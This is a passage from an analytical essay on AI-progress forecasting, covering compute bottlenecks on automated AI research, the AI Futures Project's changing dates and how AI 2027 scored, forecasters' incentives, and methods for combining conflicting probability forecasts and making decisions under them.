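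Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity from the spending choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and estimated it at 2.58. Computing power became far cheaper relative to salaries over those years, and the companies shifted so heavily towards it that salaries fell as a share of their spending, as one would expect if chips can replace people.

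Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of computing power, assuming that a useful experiment has to be close to the size of the best current models. These models grew faster than chips became cheaper, so the price of each experiment rose faster than salaries did. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that adding researchers can't make up for running fewer experiments. This time the estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the bottom row of the table.

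If the first estimate is right, an explosion is possible as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If the second is right, AI labour can't cause one. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next one easier, and in that case human researchers could have caused one without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

Their data can't settle which estimate is right. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and had to guess many of the salaries. They also assumed, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used one-third as much compute for research as for training. The exact fraction matters little, but if it changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong. The second would be affected more, because the assumption keeps the number of experiments constant.

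The main open question is how large an experiment must be to be useful. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from much smaller ones. If a test with a thousandth of the compute of a full-size one is good enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. A one-time reduction like this would not remove the limit that the supply of chips puts on research, but AI that kept getting better at predicting from small tests could keep raising that limit.

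Better algorithms alone don't provide this way out. They make each experiment more efficient, but they also improve the best models, so an experiment close to the frontier still takes the same fraction of a full training run.

### Methods that need larger models

Some methods help large models much more than small ones. The transformer, for example, brings large gains with a lot of training compute but fairly small ones with little. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Hans Gundlach and others that estimated yearly progress in pre-training at 2.5x for the largest models and 1.5x for small ones.

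A software-only explosion would have to happen without larger training runs. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. With 10 units of compute, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further, even to 1,000, adds nothing. AI researchers could then discover better methods but have to wait for a data centre big enough to use them.

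It would also make the calibration less reliable. The figure of 6.5 is based on the assumption that better algorithms and more training compute have the same effect on capability, so it could be too high once training compute stops growing.

Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because their employers needed them. Companies expected to have far more chips each year, so they had little reason to look for methods that work best on a fixed number. University researchers, who have few chips, already look for ways to get more from small training runs. AI could do the same if chips became scarce. Nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found, because the companies with the most researchers have had little reason to look.

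### Work and waiting that AI can't remove

As AI takes over more of the research, the tasks it still can't do take up a larger share of the time. Chan and colleagues point to theoretical work by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes this bottleneck. But nobody has measured which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or how much they will slow the rest.

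Anthropic has tested whether its models are better than its staff at choosing what to try next. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview's choices beat the staff's 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. That is clear progress on a skill that may become a bottleneck, though choosing the next step is easier than choosing a research programme.

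Training also takes time, however clever the researchers are. The longest runs can last three months or more. If each new generation of AI needed such a run, there could be at most four generations a year. The improvements could get larger with each generation, but progress could not become infinitely fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the more general point that capabilities can go to infinity in finite time only if the time each generation takes rapidly shrinks towards zero.

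This limit still allows very fast progress. Companies can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, and more efficient methods shorten the training run needed to reach a given capability. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence on how far either can go.

Data may become scarce too. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. Models can make their own training data in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. AI research has many tasks of this kind, so a data shortage may slow it less than it slows biology, where answers need laboratory tests.

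### Growth spurts

The loop could also pass the threshold for a while and then fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and consider it likely because AI helps with some parts of model training more than others.

Suppose training a model has two necessary parts, and each uses 50 units of compute. If AI makes one part ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 to 55. Another tenfold gain in that part only reduces the total to 50.5. However efficient that part becomes, overall efficiency can't double unless the other part improves too.

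Some improvements also have a limit. If a program uses a chip at half its capacity, perfecting the program can at most double its speed. Improving the model's design has no such obvious limit, but it's much harder to check whether a new design is better. AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, so those gains may come first and run out soonest.

METR has seen something like this on a small scale. In a July 2026 study that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of improvement. The agents' first improvements cost less, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

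If agents elsewhere level off as quickly, running more of them will do little to sustain an acceleration. Making models cheaper to run would then also add little to the loop, since that mainly provides more agents. But the experiment covered only one heavily optimised program and one generation of models. A more capable agent might keep finding improvements after its predecessor had stopped, and the experiment doesn't measure that gain.

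### Which limits the METR findings weaken

A week after METR published its assessment, Davidson went through the loop in three stages: better models lead to more research labour, more labour leads to more total research effort (which also depends on chips), and more effort leads to better models.

He revised his view of the first stage most. A moderate rise in ECI had led to a big increase in quality-adjusted labour. This weakens the objection that AI can't do enough of the research to matter, but not the objection that some essential tasks will remain.

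He changed his mind less about the second stage. He thinks the doubled pace rules out only the strictest view of compute bottlenecks, which is that extra labour achieves almost nothing unless the supply of chips also grows faster.

The table of elasticities shows that a milder bottleneck could allow the present acceleration at Anthropic and still limit progress later. At an elasticity of 0.7, the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report would make algorithms improve about 2.5 times as fast. If algorithms supply half of normal progress, the overall pace would be about 1.8 times normal, roughly what METR attributes to AI. Even unlimited labour could raise the overall pace only to about 3 times normal.

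*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck, but that this finding covers only the next year. Davidson counts it as evidence against the worry that new methods will need ever larger training runs. The evidence is modest because Anthropic's training compute is still growing, so METR could not observe what happens when that growth stops.

For the third stage, Davidson thinks a given amount of research effort has produced a little more progress than he expected, partly because reinforcement learning made progress easier for a time. He argues that people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should revise their estimate for this stage more, since something must explain the faster progress. That would make them more optimistic about what AI researchers could achieve later. But the boost from reinforcement learning could be temporary,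 in which case it is weak evidence of how much progress research effort will produce after the boost ends.

Davidson's argument depends on how many chips Anthropic gave its researchers for experiments. If Tadepalli is right that the company expanded experiment compute unusually quickly, then labour and chips grew together, and even the strictest view of compute bottlenecks could still be correct.

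## Who has been right so far, and who has reasons to lean

Most of the milestones people argue about are still in the future, so nobody yet has a record of forecasting them well. Forecasters have track records only on smaller predictions, such as benchmark scores, revenue and the speed-up of research, and forecasters on every side have made large mistakes about these. The group best known for expecting fast AI progress has recently underestimated it.

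### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) set its scenario in 2027, and many people remember the Project for predicting an intelligence explosion that year. The team later added a note that 2027 was only their single most likely year. Their medians were later, because a forecast of this kind has a long tail of late dates. *Introducing AI 2027*, by another member of the team, suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case, with about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

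| Published | Milestone | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median 2028, up from 2027 the summer before; others up to the early 2030s | First published forecast |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder, somewhat harder than the Automated Coder | Model's date 2032, up from 2027 or 2028 | Better modelling |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, down from late 2029; Lifland mid-2030, down from early 2032 | Faster growth in time horizons |
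| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo November 2027; Halstead January 2029; Lifland January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | All: probably in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The forecasters moved to later dates in December 2025 more because of a new model than because of new evidence. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that they now expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. Eleven months later, METR estimated a large speed-up in that period. The older, cruder model may have been more accurate on this point, perhaps by luck.

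Kokotajlo noticed at the time that the new model conflicted with his intuition. He felt that full coding automation couldn't be more than five years away, but he mostly went with the model. Lifland set his median about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for unnoticed mistakes and possible data shortages. A similar adjustment had seemed to work well with the previous model.

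The dates then moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his guess of the horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings his date forward by about six months, so roughly a third of his total revision came from his own judgement about what the milestone requires.

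In August all three of the Project's methods gave similar dates, and Lifland and colleagues wrote that they felt somewhat more confident. Twelve weeks later they discarded those forecasts. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder had been January 2030, but he now expected SAR, a harder milestone, in 2027.

Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest, put the chance of November's speed-up below 4 per cent. A well-calibrated forecaster should see one such surprise in every 25 forecasts, so a single miss proves little, although this one was in the quantity the model was built to predict. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's inputs and structure and reached no strong conclusions. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, the miss was much smaller than it looks.

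### How AI 2027 has scored

The scenario contained many predictions with numbers and dates, so it is unusually easy to grade. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that progress on the measurable items was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, they estimated about 75 per cent, and the August update gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent.

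The scenario starts in April 2025 and has AI go from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months later. At 65 per cent of that pace, the same progress would happen 32 to 51 months after the start, between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75 per cent, it would happen between roughly August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the true dates to be somewhat later because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

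The grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66 per cent, while taking each prediction separately gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success was growing at 66 per cent of the pace on the graph that the Project published in 2025, but that graph contained an error. The horizon was growing at 104 per cent of the pace in a central run of the model behind the graph.

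The scenario's individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, it predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

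*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, was more favourable. It found events only about a month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025, and noted that these early predictions were the easiest to verify. The two verdicts are closer than they sound, because five months of predicted progress in six months is a pace of 83 per cent.

In February, actual progress was also behind the scenario on how much AI speeds up software research, the measure most relevant to a feedback loop. Lifland and Kokotajlo had decided that the speed-up in early 2025 was lower than they originally thought, so their estimate for the end of that year was about where the scenario had begun. By November, on METR's figures, the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario, so the average grade would have been a very poor predictor of it.

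### Company leaders and sceptics

Leaders of AI companies have done poorly on short-term predictions. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, according to Salvaggio, Anthropic said that AI wrote 80 per cent of its own merged code, and few companies use AI more than Anthropic does. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. At the end of that year, nine in ten executives in the large international survey reported no effect on productivity.

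Their longer forecasts can't be judged yet. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that follows AI closely, reports that in early 2025 Amodei thought a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two to three years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI was probably three to five years away. Amodei's window opens in 2027 and Hassabis's in 2028. OpenAI did announce on time that it had built its research intern, though it set the standard and judged the result itself.

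Sceptics have also shortened their forecasts. 80,000 Hours cites Helen Toner, who pointed out that long-standing critics such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun used to think AI that could replace a human worker was decades away, and now think it is about ten years away. The Epoch Capabilities Index showed GPT-5 in line with the faster trend that began in 2024, contrary to the popular view in late 2025 that GPT-5 had flopped and progress had more or less stopped.

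A more careful argument for a slowdown also failed. By the second half of 2025, many analysts believed that reasoning models had improved mainly because companies let them think for longer, and that there weren't enough chips to get a similar improvement that way again. 80,000 Hours explained this view in January 2026, with some doubts of its own. A month later, it added an update that sentiment had reversed. Time horizons then doubled every 3.6 months.

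The argument underrated how much the cost of long thinking can fall in a year. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question to pass a difficult reasoning test called ARC-AGI-1. A year later, it matched that result for $11 per question.

Crowd forecasts followed the same swings. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for strong AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later, just before the acceleration became widely known. The large expert panel also underestimated progress, as a model matched its 2030 coding forecast soon after the survey closed.

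### What a track record can show

No forecaster has yet been proven right or wrong about a SAR. Someone who expects one in 2027 and someone who expects one in 2040 have the same record on that question, so we can compare them only by proxies.

Being accurate about one proxy doesn't make a forecaster accurate about the next. Lifland and Kokotajlo, and also 80,000 Hours, discuss a survey that asked people at the start of 2025 to predict the year's AI progress. The respondents tended to expect fast progress, and on benchmarks they were about right on average. But they expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30 billion. Revenue is also different from economic effects, which the sceptics have so far predicted better than the company leaders have.

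The direction of revisions can help show whether frequent revision is a good or bad sign. Forecasters who can tell that their date will probably move earlier should move it at once, so a long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that they are reacting too slowly. The Project's dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier at all three updates in 2026. Those three updates are only weak evidence of slow reaction, because three revisions that were equally likely to go either way would all go the same way a quarter of the time.

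In August, Lifland put 80 per cent of his probability for the Automated Coder between June 2027 and October 2070. That range is so wide that his median can move several years without contradicting anything he had said, and almost no outcome could show that he was wrong.

The Project deserves credit for making its errors visible. It published its model, graded itself and reported the unfavourable 4 per cent figure. Most members of the expert panel hardly changed their views during nine months in which AI improved rapidly. That steadiness isn't evidence of good calibration, because someone who says only that AI will transform the economy over decades never has to issue a correction.

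### Money and reputation

Anthropic was going public, so it had an obvious reason to want investors to believe in fast progress. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, more than any company before it. Its shares began trading on 19 November, two weeks after METR's report appeared. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) puts its valuation at the start of trading at $1.5 trillion.

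Salvaggio mentions the share sale alongside the report, which he says Anthropic commissioned, and says METR has close ties to the industry. "Commissioned" wrongly suggests that METR was paid for the report, but METR does have those ties. It depends on companies for access, and an evaluator that embarrassed a company might not be given access again.

METR's conduct gives little sign that this softened its judgement. METR criticised an Anthropic risk report in May. Anthropic then gave it much deeper access, and METR still criticised a later report in November. Both times it accused Anthropic of understating the danger, which is the direction in which a safety organisation might lean. METR's independence from Anthropic doesn't make it neutral about AI risk.

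Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate its progress. Fast progress attracts investors, but a doubled pace also triggers the company's safety obligations and may invite regulation. In August, it told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The estimate was just below two, so Anthropic could have made it sound more exciting. Its later warning about the threshold appeared in a share filing, where investors can sue over misleading claims, so it may have reflected legal caution as much as a wish to boast. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, as Brinsa describes. His motives are hard to judge, because a leading company can sincerely fear a race and also benefit if its rivals slow down.

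Safety groups depend on urgency for attention and donations. The AI Futures Project used its November forecast to argue for an immediate pause. It published the forecast quickly, with a warning that the modelling might contain errors. A deliberate slowdown would also leave the forecast untested. However, in December 2025 the Project pushed its predicted dates back by several years, even though this made its cause look less pressing. It had also planned earlier to pay thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios.

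Academics and commentators have less money at stake in the answer, but often their reputations are at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter is named after their thesis, AI as Normal Technology, so a change of mind would be unusually public. Researchers who have spent years explaining why language models can't reason have a similar incentive to look for the next obstacle. Such people do change their minds, as Marcus and LeCun did when they shortened their forecasts from decades to ten years, but the new forecasts can't be tested until the mid-2030s.

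A claim deserves less weight the more likely the speaker would be to make it if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that progress has or hasn't accelerated. If a company raising money would announce an acceleration nine times in ten when there was one and six times in ten when there wasn't, its announcement should raise the reader's probability only from 50 to 60 per cent. If an outside evaluator would report an acceleration eight times in ten when there was one and twice in ten when there wasn't, its report should raise the probability from 50 to 80 per cent. These figures are invented, but the same test applies to a safety group that reports an emergency and to a career sceptic who finds no sign of one. Both deserve more weight when they reach conclusions that are inconvenient for them.

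### Many forecasts from a few sources

The people who expect a SAR soon read and advise one another. Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help with her essay on METR's report. Kokotajlo's August estimate of coding uplift used a private figure from Greenblatt, and he lengthened his doubling time partly out of respect for Greenblatt's and Lifland's opinions. Greenblatt also supplied the weights in Kwa's and Tadepalli's calculations, which reach lower estimates of uplift, so the same few people influence both sides of some disputes.

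Sceptics share sources too. Naam, Garicano and Imas all rely on the economic argument that ideas become harder to find, so their agreement partly reflects a shared model.

Such overlap makes averaging forecasts less useful. If *n* forecasters are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred to just under two. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI forecasters, but most of the November revisions followed from a single report, so it was probably high that month.

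### The case that insiders were right

In 2026, it would have been a mistake to discount insiders' forecasts because of their interests. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote that some company researchers they respected were saying, in public and in private, that they expected automated AI research sooner than the three did. The three gave this only a little weight, since many other researchers expected it later. By November, their own forecasts had moved much closer to those of the insiders. Mowshowitz thinks outsiders should have made that shift months earlier, and asks why anyone needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal pace.

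Part of the answer is that the insiders disagreed. In spring, Anthropic's official documents put the effect of AI on progress well short of a doubling, while some researchers predicted automation within a few years. It is easy to pick out the people who were right afterwards. METR's assessment also cannot fully confirm that the insiders were right, since much of its evidence came from them.

Insiders can see unreleased models and how colleagues use them, and their reports about the current pace of research have been more accurate than most outside guesses. This access gives them no advantage in predicting how fast a hospital or an accounting firm will change, which is the kind of change Altman's claim about 2025 got wrong. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 requires its leaders to judge both how fast their research is moving and how far it still has to go. The deadline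 for that prediction is months away.

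## How to reason when forecasts say six months and six years

Readers can't tell from track records and incentives which forecaster to believe, so they have to work with several forecasts. One or two small assumptions can account for much of the difference between them.

### One trend, four dates

Kinniment and colleagues put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. Suppose one forecaster thinks AI will take over research when the horizon reaches a month of full-time work, or 167 hours. The horizon would then have to double 2.6 times. Another forecaster thinks research depends on much longer projects and sets the bar at ten years of work, or about 20,000 hours, which would take 9.5 doublings.

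They may also expect the horizon to grow at different speeds, depending on whether they think its recent pace will last or return to the older trend. The horizon has recently doubled every 3.6 months, but Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, put the doubling time since 2019 at roughly seven months.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 27 hours | If each takes 3.6 months | If each takes 7 months |
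|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 2.6 | About 9 months (September 2027) | About 18 months (mid-2028) |
| Ten years of work (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | 2.9 years (autumn 2029) | 5.6 years (mid-2032) |

The answers run from about 9 months to 5.6 years, although both forecasters accept every measurement.

The doubling time may also change. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 20,000 hours in about 23 months instead of 34. If each takes 10 per cent longer, it takes about 53 months. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) pointed out that changing a single number like this rate in the AI Futures Project's model could move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

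Errors in today's horizon usually matter less. ErnestScribbler calculated that one kind of systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would move every date in the table by four to eight months. Today's horizon matters much more if the benchmark is a poor guide to real work. Naam estimated a horizon of 12 minutes for OpenAI's own agents at 80 per cent success. Reaching 167 hours from there would take 9.7 doublings, or 2.9 years at the faster speed and 5.7 at the slower one. Some of that delay comes from the stricter success rate.

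A forecast by Cotra shows how quickly such assumptions can be called into question. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 in case progress had sped up. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative, because METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). The 27 hours measured in November is close to her original median, but it comes from a new and harder set of tasks, so it doesn't settle whether she was right in January or in March.

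These calculations are only illustrative, because nobody knows what a horizon of ten years would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that last months involve other people. METR concludes in its note that it can't tell from these tasks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that its human completion times are similar to those of a new hire or freelancer, so an employee who knows the project may need much less time.

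Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. If that ratio still held, a 27-hour horizon in software would correspond to 16 to 40 minutes on those tasks.

A more basic problem with extending any such curve is that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale with equal steps, according to *General capability* (Lewis, 2026). The doubling from 27 to 54 hours might be a much smaller or larger advance than the one from 5,000 to 10,000. A forecaster can calculate when the curve will cross 20,000 hours and still not know whether AI will be able to run a research programme by then.

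### Combining two forecasts

Suppose one expert gives an 80 per cent chance that a milestone will arrive within a year, and another gives 5 per cent. The plain average is 42.5 per cent.

Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which for two forecasts is the square root of their product. A probability of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1 in favour, and 5 per cent means 1 to 19, so the geometric mean is the square root of 4 × 1/19, or about 0.46 to 1. That corresponds to a probability of about 31 per cent.

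The plain average is better when the experts disagree about one decisive assumption and the reader can't tell who is right. For example, the 80 per cent might depend on METR's unpublished evidence being sound and the 5 per cent on its being badly flawed, with each expert willing to accept the other's number if wrong about that. If the reader considers the two possibilities equally likely, the chance of the milestone is the average, 42.5 per cent. *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends this rule to a reader who doesn't know which expert to trust. If one expert says 10 per cent and the other 1 per cent, the average is 5.5 per cent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2 per cent.

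The geometric mean of the odds is better when the experts have heard each other's arguments and already allowed for being wrong. It gives more weight to extreme probabilities. If the sceptic said 0.1 per cent instead of 5, the plain average would fall only from 42.5 to 40 per cent, but the geometric mean would fall from 31 to 6. That is sensible if the sceptic has good grounds for odds of almost a thousand to one against. If the sceptic was careless, their estimate gets far too much weight. A single forecast of zero also makes the result zero, whatever the other forecasters think.

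The rules also handle new evidence differently. Suppose both experts learn something that is twice as likely if the milestone is near. The geometric mean rises to 48 per cent whether the experts update before the reader combines their forecasts or the reader combines them and then updates. The plain average rises to 49 per cent if the experts update first and 60 per cent if the reader combines first. The two averages differ because the optimist thought the evidence more likely than the sceptic did, so a reader who uses plain averages should also give the optimist more weight after seeing the evidence.

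Simple averaging is the most widely used way to combine forecasts in fields from meteorology to medical diagnosis, and it often beats more elaborate methods, according to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021). But the average tends to be too close to 50 per cent. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* attributes this partly to the fact that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 100 per cent. If the evidence supports 97 per cent, a forecaster can be 30 points too low but at most 3 points too high, so random errors pull the average towards the middle. The paper suggests that taking the geometric mean of the odds arguably avoids this.

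Whether we average the probabilities or take the geometric mean of the odds makes little difference when experts disagree only moderately. In their November debate, Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent to an intelligence explosion before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20 per cent. If we take Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50 per cent, the plain average is 35 per cent and the geometric mean of the odds gives 33 per cent.

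Averaging dates is usually a mistake. The midpoint between six months and six years is a little over three years, and both forecasters may think the milestone is unlikely to arrive then. The table shows two such views with invented numbers.

| When the milestone arrives | Fast view | Slow view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 80% | 5% | 42.5% |
| After 1 to 4 years | 15% | 15% | 15% |
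| Later than 4 years | 5% | 80% | 42.5% |

Someone who plans for the average date prepares for the least likely period, between one and four years. The median of the combined forecast falls in the same period, so a planner needs the whole column of probabilities.

Even one person's forecast can mislead when it is reported as a single date, because an official who hears only that date will probably imagine a much narrower range than the forecaster intended. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord used Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its median was 2030, but its 80 per cent range ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord calculated that the forecast gave a 28 per cent chance of such AI arriving in the current US presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that and 24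 per cent in later ones.

### When equally informed people disagree

Philosophers have argued for decades about how far people should change their minds when they learn that an equally capable and well-informed person disagrees. In a standard example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out one person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45.

On the conciliatory view, both people should now consider the two answers about equally likely, because neither has any reason beyond their own calculations to think the other made the mistake. Ord applies similar reasoning to AI. He argues that a person who keeps a narrow range of dates has to assume that peers who disagree seldom see things more clearly, when real peers would do so half the time. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 per cent range from 3 to 100 years. According to Wiblin,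 Ord still could not rule out in August that it would arrive within nine months.

Defenders of standing firm reply that when two friends add up a bill and get different answers, one of them may be right. The prices on the bill support that friend's answer even if the other friend makes a mistake. Likewise, they argue, a forecaster with a good argument shouldn't move halfway toward another forecast just because a clever person made an error. But people who have made a mistake usually feel just as sure of their reasoning, so standing firm makes most sense for someone who can identify the other person's error.

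Many able philosophers reject the conciliatory view, so the view implies that its own supporters should be less confident in it.

It is also hard to say who counts as a peer in AI forecasting. The friends have split many bills before, but nobody has a track record of forecasting when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. People who disagree about the date also tend to disagree about research taste, the need for chips and the reliability of METR's evidence, so each can judge the other a poor forecaster because of views that are themselves part of the dispute. A reasonable response is to move one's forecast part of the way towards the other side's, and further where one's confidence rests on a judgement others can't check.

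If ten forecasters routinely move towards the group's view before they publish, their agreement may give readers far fewer than ten separate judgements. It would help if each published two numbers, one from their own analysis and one that also takes account of what others think.

How far to move also depends on whether the forecasters relied on the same evidence. Suppose two forecasters start with a 50 per cent probability that the milestone is near, and each finds a different, independent clue that is twice as likely if it is near as if it is not. Each now says 67 per cent. A reader who learns about both clues should double the odds twice, from 1:1 to 4:1, and say 80 per cent. If both forecasters read the same report, there is only one clue and the reader should stop at 67 per cent. Both pooling rules give 67 per cent in either case, so the reader has to ask what evidence each forecast used.

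The November revisions are closer to the second case, since most of them followed from METR's assessment.

People who hold different evidence should exchange it before they consider splitting the difference. Anthropic's redactions prevent a full exchange, so outsiders have some reason to defer to METR about the company's current pace. If people have seen the same evidence and still disagree, either they started from different assumptions or at least one of them has reasoned badly. Moving towards the other person's view then helps protect against one's own errors, but counting more people who share the same assumption adds little.

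### How far one piece of evidence should move a forecast

Bayes' rule determines how much new evidence should change the weight given to each view. The reader multiplies each view's starting weight by the probability of the evidence if that view is correct, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

Suppose a reader gives the fast and slow views equal weight. A certain sign has a 70 per cent chance of appearing by next summer under the fast view and a 10 per cent chance under the slow view. If the sign appears, multiplying each weight by its chance gives 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for the fast view and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the slow view, so the weight on the fast view rises to 0.35 / 0.40, or 87.5 per cent. If the sign doesn't appear, the products are 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the weight on the fast view falls to 0.15 / 0.60, or 25 per cent.

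These weights also give the chance of the milestone itself, assuming the fast view still puts it at 80 per cent and the slow view at 5 per cent whether or not the sign appears. The reader's estimate starts at 42.5 per cent, then rises to about 71 per cent if the sign appears or falls to about 24 per cent if it doesn't.

The reader's forecast changes more if the sign appears than if it doesn't, because the reader gave it only a 40 per cent chance of appearing. Before the result is known, the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, must average to zero. A reader who expects next summer's news to raise the forecast on average should raise it today.

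How far the sign should shift your estimate depends heavily on how likely it would be if the slow view were true. If that likelihood were 50 per cent instead of 10, seeing the sign would raise the probability of the fast view only from 50 to 58 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow economic change even if laboratories make rapid progress, so another impressive laboratory result is weak evidence against their view of the economy.

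Evidence is often ambiguous in this way. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 per cent in March to 35 per cent in October. Better models would produce that rise, but so would researchers learning which tasks to delegate, and the mix of tasks did change.

METR's test in which models design new evaluations of AI can also be read in two ways. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, yet Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Someone who expects fast progress can feel confirmed by the improvement, and a sceptic by the lack of useful designs, unless they wrote down beforehand how likely they considered each result.

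Counting the same evidence twice is another common error. A second, independent sign with the same probabilities would raise the probability of the fast view from 87.5 to 98 per cent. But if both signs came from the same set of test scores, the second might add almost nothing. The calculation also assumes that one of the two views is right. The sign might be just as likely under a third view that puts the milestone at some other time, so it is safer to leave some weight for views that nobody has yet described.

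### Deciding while the dispute continues

Suppose preparing for the milestone would cost a government 10 units, and being caught unprepared would cost it 100. If preparation prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of the milestone is above 10 per cent. Both combined forecasts, 31 and 42.5 per cent, are far above that, so preparing is worthwhile whichever of the two methods the government uses to combine the individual forecasts.

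If preparation cost 35 units, the two rules would give different advice, and the choice between them would deserve careful thought. If it cost only 2, even the expert who said 5 per cent should favour preparing. People who disagree strongly about dates can therefore agree about what to do, as Kokotajlo and Erdil did when they accepted that either of their probabilities justified serious preparation.

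This reasoning is easy to abuse because, as Sarma and colleagues note, anyone can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. They also list costs of acting too early that are easy to overlook: rules that large companies can afford but start-ups can't, limits on AI tools that people use for defence, and research that nobody pursues. If an emergency measure costs 50 units once these are included, neither combined forecast justifies it.

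The probability of an event also doesn't show how much an action would change the outcome. A three-year training programme would finish too late if the milestone arrives in six months. The next table compares three policies by their total cost, again with invented numbers.

| Policy | Cost if the milestone comes in 6 months | Cost if it comes in 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 20 |
| Build testing capacity and emergency plans | 40 | 10 |
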